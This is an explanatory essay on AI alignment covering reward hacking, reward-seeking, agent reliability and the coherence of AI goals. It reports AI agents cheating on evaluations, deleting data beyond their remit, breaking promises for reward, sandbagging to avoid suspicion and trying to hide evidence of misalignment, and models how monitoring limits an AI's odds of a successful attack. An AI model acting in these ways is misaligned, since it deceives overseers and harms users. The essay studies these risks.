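Dung cites studies suggesting that language models represent the truth internally more accurately than they state it, so they would have at least some of the necessary knowledge. That makes training the more likely explanation, though an experiment that varied the penalty for a wrong answer would be better evidence.

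When a model guesses because of how it was scored, the problem resembles the boat race more than CoinRun. Developers who score a model only on right answers have declared an objective that rewards bluffing, and the model has learned that objective.

### Cheating by capable models

Reward hacking used to happen in video games, and it now happens in the office work that companies sell AI agents to do. An early sign was a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, described in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026). The researchers told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces, and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

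In this case, o3 lacked the ability to win the game fairly, and it pursued the wrong aim by cheating. It was also literally doing what it had been told, so a sceptic could blame the instructions.

That excuse is less convincing where the rules are explicit. All the frontier models in cybersecurity evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules forbid, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. Two of the models tried to cheat even though they understood what the institute wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but allowed itself exceptions. The institute used a second AI model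 to check the full record of each model's reasoning and actions for violations, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the checker may have missed some.

The security company Gray Swan measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

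Cheating rates vary widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. According to Faisal, Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Low rates show that developers can make cheating rare, at least on these tasks, but not exactly how they do it. A more capable model may cheat less because it can do more of the work without a shortcut, so these figures don't separate a model's ability from its aims.

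Agents that behave well alone may also behave worse in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

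This is close to the test for inability, because the models stayed the same and whether they cheated depended largely on what they had seen of other agents' work. The result also creates a problem for a developer who has declared that agents must not cheat, since catching one agent is not enough once others have seen what it did.

### What models learn from being graded

Cheating shows that a model isn't pursuing the objective people had in mind, but it doesn't show what the model is pursuing instead. One possibility is reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the model predicts its grader will reward. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers in training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly as they intended.

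*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate the two. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of programming and an OpenAI leadership that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then compared the styles of the programs the two copies wrote.

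Say f is a harmless feature of style, such as using double quotation marks and not single ones, and R is the share of programs that have it. G is the grader, D is the developer, and the subscripts show what each prefers. The measure is

R(G_f, D_not-f) − R(G_not-f, D_f).

A model scores above zero if it sides with the grader, below zero if it sides with the developer, and about zero if it ignores both. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader and someone else, because if they only described the grader's taste, a model might adopt it on the assumption that users shared it.

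To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, its results were slightly wrong for the version trained to please the user, which still leaned towards the grader. The researchers blame this on its weak training, and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

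They then applied the method to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late snapshots. Results changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

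Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents now described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
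|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot could keep a promise, and usually did if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty had come to depend on the reward it expected. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, gives an example that needed no invented documents. A user asked a late snapshot of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

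Training a model to cheat also seems to make it more reward-seeking in general. Redwood Research had taught two open models to tamper with the tests that checked their programs. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original version of the first model to 86 in the version that cheated, but only from 2 to 15 in the second model. The invented documents did not mention the tricks these models had learned, so the change probably went beyond those tricks.

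All the evidence of a trend during training comes from a single run of one model, on fairly short and simple tasks. The snapshots were not the product that OpenAI released. Fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably.

A gap in the grader's favour also does not show what objective the model has learned. A model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could plausibly produce, and these motives carry different risks.

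### Whether training instils the objective

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more sweeping claim in an essay published by MIRI. He argues that even training a system very hard on an exact objective does not make it keep pursuing that objective in new conditions. He cites evolution as evidence. Natural selection optimised humans for one simple thing, passing on their genes, but produced people who don't pursue it and who invented contraception.

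Yudkowsky adds that developers have no general way to give a system a particular aim, or to verify that the system has it, because they can only score behaviour. He also explains why abilities should carry over to new conditions better than aims do. A system with a false belief about the world makes bad predictions, which training corrects. But training does not correct a wrong aim if it always leads to the same behaviour as the right one during that training. For example, the CoinRun agent was corrected for mistakes in getting past obstacles, but not for heading towards the wall instead of the coin.

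Evolution is a single case, though, and a loose analogy. Developers can study what a system has learned and change its training; natural selection has no equivalent. Yudkowsky anticipates this kind of objection and replies that it dismisses the only known example of an optimisation process that produced general intelligence. Evolution is a fair reason to worry, but it can't show that the same thing will happen every time. The 2 per cent of randomly placed coins is a small counterexample, at least when somebody has noticed the gap between the declared and learned objectives.

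The o3 results complicate the claim further. More training on rewards made the model more responsive to what it thought the grader would reward, so something like the reward did become part of what it pursued. But this took it further from what OpenAI's leadership wanted. The results better fit another point on Yudkowsky's list, that a reward is not a reliable sign that a system did what people wanted, because the system can also earn it by deceiving them. Bringing the learned objective closer to the reward therefore helps only if the reward matches what people want.

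So presupposition (a), that today's developers can make AI systems carry out any objective they declare, is still false in 2026, although the typical failure has changed. Many of the products that Raji and colleagues examined could not have done their jobs whatever their instructions. The late o3 snapshot was able to keep its promise but broke it, and better technology doesn't automatically fix that kind of failure.

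### Whether the market will fix it

Dung gives two reasons why the risk from more advanced systems might be lower than it seems. The first is that misaligned systems tend to be less useful. A chatbot that makes things up is a poor source of information, and hardly anyone would buy a self-driving car that gave less weight to its passengers' safety than they did. The second is that a more capable system may generalise better from the feedback it gets.

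A critic can go further and argue that if misalignment spoils the product, companies have a strong reason to get rid of it, and those that fail will lose customers. Presupposition (b), that future developers will be able to make systems carry out any objective they declare, would then come true through ordinary competition.

Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the testing organisation METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In Gray Swan's tests a few months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1 per cent of runs. The tests are different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but customers' complaints probably contributed to it.

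However, competition is best at correcting faults that customers can see, and a reward-seeking model behaves well wherever it expects to be checked. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model to behave better may only teach it more about what graders look for. In one case they cite, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

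Some misaligned behavior also helps sell products. For example, a confident guess can look better than an admission of ignorance. Brennan points out that people want a chatbot to be pleasant and accept correction, but that developers don't know how to achieve this without also making it agree with users when they are wrong.

Dung doesn't rely on the market either. A system that outperformed people in important fields would be so valuable that companies and armies would want to use it despite the danger. A system that could hide its aims would look safe and useful until it was in use. More capable systems should also be better at finding gaps between a reward and its purpose, and people will find it harder to judge their work.

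If competition did make (b) true, it would remove goal misgeneralisation and leave misspecification, the older of the two worries. Developers and anyone else who used their systems could then get exactly what they asked for, even if they asked for the wrong thing or meant harm.

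## Why a system can be capable without being reliable

A system that learns the wrong objective must still be good at pursuing it before anyone loses control. A sceptic may fairly say that software that botches a refund is unlikely to outwit the people who run it. Whether this unreliability keeps a system from being dangerous depends on what happens to the system after a failed attempt, because some dangerous actions have to succeed only once and a system that can keep trying may eventually manage one.

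### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is what a system can do at its best, while reliability is how consistently it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how predictably it fails. A burglar who can open one safe in twenty is unreliable but still a threat to banks.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. One of her examples of a reliable but unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. In the most likely account, no component failed. Sensors in the craft's legs gave off a brief signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. The programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software switched off the engines in mid-air.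 A car that often won't start is the opposite case, since it is unreliable but seldom injures anyone.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI agent can be consistent, robust and accurate in estimating its chances of success "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". Such an agent would be more dangerous than an erratic one with the same goals. The sceptic is therefore right that unreliability gives people some protection, and the disagreement is about how much.

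### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries think about reliability, and found four recurring dimensions. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

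The scores below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* and run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

| Dimension | What it means | How the researchers tested it | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | They ran every task five times | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | It copes when conditions change | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | 0.84 to 0.99 |
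| Predictability | Its confidence shows how likely it is to succeed | They asked it to rate its own confidence after each task | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Its failures do little harm | They had a language model look for broken rules and rate the damage | 0.77 to 1.00 |

Part of the consistency score has a simple formula. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

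(2p − 1)².

The researchers average this score over all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. One that succeeds half the time scores 0. A customer service agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

An agent can therefore have a high consistency score because it rarely succeeds. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed 16.7 per cent of its tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost as high as the 0.85 of the most accurate agent, which completed 80.0 per cent. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, completed about half of its tasks.

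Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. One agent scored 0.97 on safety even though it broke a rule in about 6 per cent of its tasks, with violations of roughly medium severity. The researchers also describe a real-world incident in which an AI assistant made by the company Replit deleted a live database, although its instructions forbade this.

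Overall reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Most agents performed well when a tool broke, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

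How small the gain in reliability looks depends partly on the scale. The least reliable agent fell 0.31 short of a perfect reliability score and the most reliable fell 0.13 short, a reduction of more than half. The same two agents failed 83.3 and 25.4 per cent of tasks, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Measured this way, reliability lags behind accuracy, but not by much.

Rabanser and colleagues also describe the four dimensions as independent of capability. They are defined that way, but in the results the more accurate agents were usually more reliable too. One of the exceptions was an agent that completed 27.6 per cent of its tasks and scored 0.76 for overall reliability, while an agent that completed 52.8 per cent scored 0.73. The study used two benchmarks and one set of scaffolding for each, so it is hard to know how far these results extend to other work.

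### When failure is cheap

Suppose an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a computer each time it tries. It would be too unreliable to sell as a product. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that 60 in a row fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent. By the formula above, this system would also score 0.81 for outcome consistency, because it almost always fails.

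The sceptic's case is stronger when a plan has many steps and each of them must work. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete a 100-step plan only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that the agents of the time did have this problem, as they seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

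A long plan is much more likely to succeed if the system can tell when a step has gone wrong. If it notices every failed step and can retry it once, each step fails only once in 10,000 times, and the plan succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. Restarting the whole plan also helps, since five independent attempts, each with a 37 per cent chance of success, give about a 90 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Long plans need high reliability mainly when mistakes stay hidden or can't be undone.

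People can also make failure expensive by watching. Give the burgling system back its 5 per cent chance, and suppose that whenever it fails, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody notices and stops it for good. Each try now has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds, with a probability of 5 per cent.
- It fails and somebody stops the system, with a probability of 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5 per cent.
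- It fails unnoticed, with a probability of 85.5 per cent, and the system tries again.

Only the first two outcomes end the story, so the system succeeds before anyone stops it with a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34 per cent. If s is the chance of success and d is the chance that people catch a failure, the general formula is

s / (s + (1 − s)d).

Even guards who catch only one failure in ten cut the danger from near certainty to about one in three. The danger would drop below 10 per cent if they caught half the failures, and would be about 84 per cent if they caught only one in a hundred.

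In practice, d would change. A guard who catches one attempt may look harder for the next, or shut down every other copy of the system. But a capable system may be able to make its failures harder to notice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that would take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always failed would have achieved nothing.

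In the same way, a 5 per cent success rate might mean that a system can always break into one computer in twenty and never into the other nineteen. Sixty tries at one of those nineteen would all fail, but one try at each of 60 computers brings the chance of at least one success back to about 95 per cent. Retrying works best for a system that can change its target or its method.

A system that gets only one attempt has neither option. It also needs to know when to make the attempt, and current agents are not very good at this. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

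Unreliability is therefore good protection against a sudden seizure of power, which would probably take a long plan, leave little room for a second attempt and happen in front of people with strong reasons to stop it. It is poor protection against searching software for a flaw or sending fraudulent messages to thousands of people, because a failed attempt has little consequence for the system and success is easy to recognise. It may or may not prevent an agent from copying itself beyond its operators' reach, depending on how closely they are watching.

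### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do, METR's time horizon, is defined at a chosen level of reliability. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

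METR models the chance that an agent succeeds at a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 80 per cent and solving for t gives

80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

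The 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of only a little over one hour. The shorter horizon matters more to a company that wants to leave the agent alone with its accounts, and even an 80 per cent success rate may be far too low. Someone who can run the agent twenty times and keep the one result that works should care more about the longer horizon.

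METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The result would also be very sensitive to β. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of about seven minutes if β is 1, and about four seconds if β is 0.5.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete, so the figure does not mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a day and a half, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most have clear criteria that a computer can check. The people METR times are skilled but new to the work, so they are slower than somebody who already knows the project. METR has also found that agents do worse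 on messier tasks.

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of the test introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; it estimated the times for the rest. Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring, but according to The Decoder, only five tasks in the collection are 16 hours or longer. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

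GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June because it cheated so often. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons for the model, depending on how it scored the cheating:

| How METR scored the cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
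| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting the cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wanted the task done properly, but less sense for somebody who fears losing control. Getting at hidden code takes skill, and an agent that does so against the rules has not shown that it is harmless, so a low task score can hide the abilities that matter most for danger.

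METR published an updated test with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. Its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues "and are getting harder to measure". According to a report by The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

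Outside researchers have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

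Equal proportional increases in AI's time horizon also don't correspond to equal increases in task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the time horizon doubles every few months, that does not mean AI becomes twice as capable each time.

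### How well AI works in late 2026

When Raji and colleagues wrote that AI must work "at all" before it can work too well, they could point to a long list of products that did not. On well-defined problems, that condition has now been met at a very high level. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark whose hardest part, Tier 4, was meant to resist AI for years. The best model scored about 5 per cent when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

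In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), the same model got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, for less than $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, and reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra has come close on FrontierMath's hardest problems, which leaves little room for inconsistency. If its usual success rate there is 97.6 per cent, its average outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2 × 0.976 − 1)², or about 0.91. At 80 per cent accuracy, the minimum is only 0.36.

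The Princeton results do not cover GPT-6 Astra or its successors, so they may understate how reliable the newest agents are. But there are other signs that high scores on well-defined problems do not carry over to every kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the tests and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

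*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap, using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own staff's work. Naam's figures imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an estimate that extends METR's results with other benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the leading models of September. When Naam compares the same models, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Some of the tasks staff gave the AI may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and the benchmark estimate is an extrapolation. Even so, a gap of this size is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

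The 2022 premise that AI does not work is therefore now too broad, since it is false for difficult mathematics and many programming tasks. It was still fair to say that the agents tested up to mid-2026 did not work reliably without supervision, especially on open-ended tasks. That unreliability is a good reason not to put an agent in charge of a payroll, but a weaker reason to think that the agent cannot do anything dangerous.

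METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol gives the sceptic some support. METR focused on testing what the model could do because it thought that limited capability, more than alignment, kept the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from current models down. But capability has been rising quickly, and METR expected alignment to matter more as models became more capable.

The recent gains are also concentrated where AI's unreliability protects people least. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. A system that can check its own results can discard its failures and try again. Breaking into a computer suits this trial and error much better than running a government does, because an intruder soon knows whether an attempt has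 worked.

Some dangers require a reliable AI, so unreliability offers protection against them, but AI companies are trying hard to make their systems more reliable. Customers want agents they can leave alone for a week, and whatever helps an agent finish a long, legitimate project without mistakes will probably help it finish other long projects, including harmful ones.

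## Whether a dangerous system needs consistent aims

Presupposition (c) holds that future AI systems will effectively pursue some objective, whether or not anyone declared it. A very capable system might not fit this description. It could do the task at hand and have no further aim, or its aim could change from day to day. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google, argued that the usual fear of superintelligence rests on an unstated assumption that very intelligent machines will also be very consistent.

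### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein calls something coherent if its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a single, well-defined goal. Bostrom's paperclip machine is about as coherent as anything could be. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, but they are far less coherent, since they change their minds and sabotage their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein therefore proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent, or more of a "hot mess", it tends to be.

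*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, describes a small survey that tested the idea. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group had to consider how well a single fixed goal would explain each entry's behaviour and how far the entry avoided "self-undermining behavior". None of the participants knew the hypothesis.

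One group ranked living creatures, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. In all three categories, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that building very intelligent machines was unlikely to lead to superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal.

In the discussion of the original post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, readers found many faults with the survey. Only two of the five people who ranked intelligence put the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. The people who ranked coherence disagreed widely with each other, and they may have taken "coherent" to mean "easy to describe". An oak's behaviour is easier to describe than a rat's, but a thirsty oak will not pull a lever to get water, so it hardly seems to be pursuing a goal.

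The list of organisations may also have favoured well-known ones. If organisations become well known by being either intelligent or coherent, such a list would leave out those that are neither. The more intelligent organisations on the list could then look less coherent, even if the two qualities are unrelated among organisations in general.

The survey is therefore weak evidence about anything except how a few researchers use the word "coherent". But the assumption Sohl-Dickstein identified is real, and others had doubted it for different reasons.

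### Systems that only resemble goal-seekers

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe. One gap concerns the word "goal", because the argument works best for a utility maximiser, which scores every possible outcome on one fixed scale and always takes the action with the best expected score. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that would raise its score even slightly, so almost any goal is dangerous in a powerful enough maximiser.

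Nothing physical can do all the calculations this requires, so Grace calls every real goal-seeker a "pseudo-agent" and places them roughly along a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a cleverer thermostat that might also control the windows is a little further along. A system near the other end keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

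Grace thinks many systems could be useful with aims that are far from consistent. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules, such as which way to move when it is in the hallway. It would not look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and nothing in its design would push it to become more single-minded. Customers might even prefer such a machine, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

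One reply is that an incoherent system loses out by its own standards and so has a reason to reform itself. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. A trader could lead it in a circle back to the fruit it started with, charging a small fee each time it swaps for a fruit it prefers.

Grace uses these preferences to show that a system's attempt to reform itself can fail. The system notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but it now values bananas and pears equally, so it can still cycle among the three. Grace guesses that such attempts fail less often than they succeed, but doesn't know.

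These are good reasons to doubt that every advanced AI will become a maximiser, but they are less reassuring about systems in the middle of the spectrum. Grace admits that humans may not be very far along it and are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. One sign she listed that this gap in the argument matters is a market mostly for systems that transform inputs without trying to bring anything about. Such a market looks less likely now that companies compete to sell agents.

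### Two ways to be wrong

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions about coherence with measurements of errors. They used a standard result from statistics. If you make many attempts at something and square the distance between each attempt and the right answer, the average splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance from the average attempt to the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance from each attempt to the average attempt. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

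error incoherence = variance / error.

It runs from 0, when a system makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a company owes a supplier £100 and asks two AI systems how much to pay. System A always answers £110. Its bias is 10 and its variance is zero, so its error is 100 and its error incoherence is 0. System B answers £90 half the time and £110 the other half. Its average answer is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 100. Its error is therefore also 100, but its error incoherence is 1.

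The difference appears when the company runs each system several times and averages the results. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n but does not change the bias.

| Runs averaged | Error of System A | Error of System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 |
| 25 | 100 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

This only helps if the company collects the answers before it pays anyone. If it makes a separate payment after every run, then after 100 payments System A has overpaid by £1,000, while System B's total is typically wrong by about £100 because its mistakes largely cancel out. Consistent errors add up in one direction, much as the actions of a system with a wrong goal would. But each payment is wrong by £10 in both cases, so System B would be no safer if one wrong payment were enough to cause a disaster.

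### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In most experiments, they ran each question or task at least 30 times. Some questions were multiple-choice, taken from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Others asked the models about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. In SWE-bench, agents repaired real software, and automatic tests checked the result. Every task scored for bias needed a right or desired answer, because bias can't be defined without one.

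The clearest finding is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For example, Sonnet 4 gave opposite answers in different runs when asked about being disconnected.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared different runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between longer and shorter runs.

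Averaging reduced variance, as it does for System B. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size. They note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't go back and try again.

On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were as incoherent or more so, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions their variance shrank more slowly than their bias. Incoherence on these questions also rose with size in Gemma 3, another family of open models, but not in Llama 3.

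The researchers also built a toy version of a goal-seeking machine. They took a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

which has its lowest point at b. The matrix A sets the shape of the bowl, which curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. An ordinary optimisation program walked downhill in small steps of fixed length from 20,000 starting points, taking 4,096 steps each time. The researchers then trained language-model-style networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict the program's next step from its current position. Finally, they let each network walk by itself for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points.

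Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably over many steps. If advanced AI developed in the same order, most of its failures would come from pursuing the right objective unreliably.

The experiment gives little reason to hope for that. Every training example led towards the same lowest point, so, unlike in CoinRun, there was no other objective a network could learn by mistake. The networks also always chose the most likely next digit, so each would have taken the same path every time it started from the same point. The variance in this experiment comes from differences between starting points, which isn't quite the same as a system behaving differently on repeated runs from one starting point.

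### What the measure leaves out

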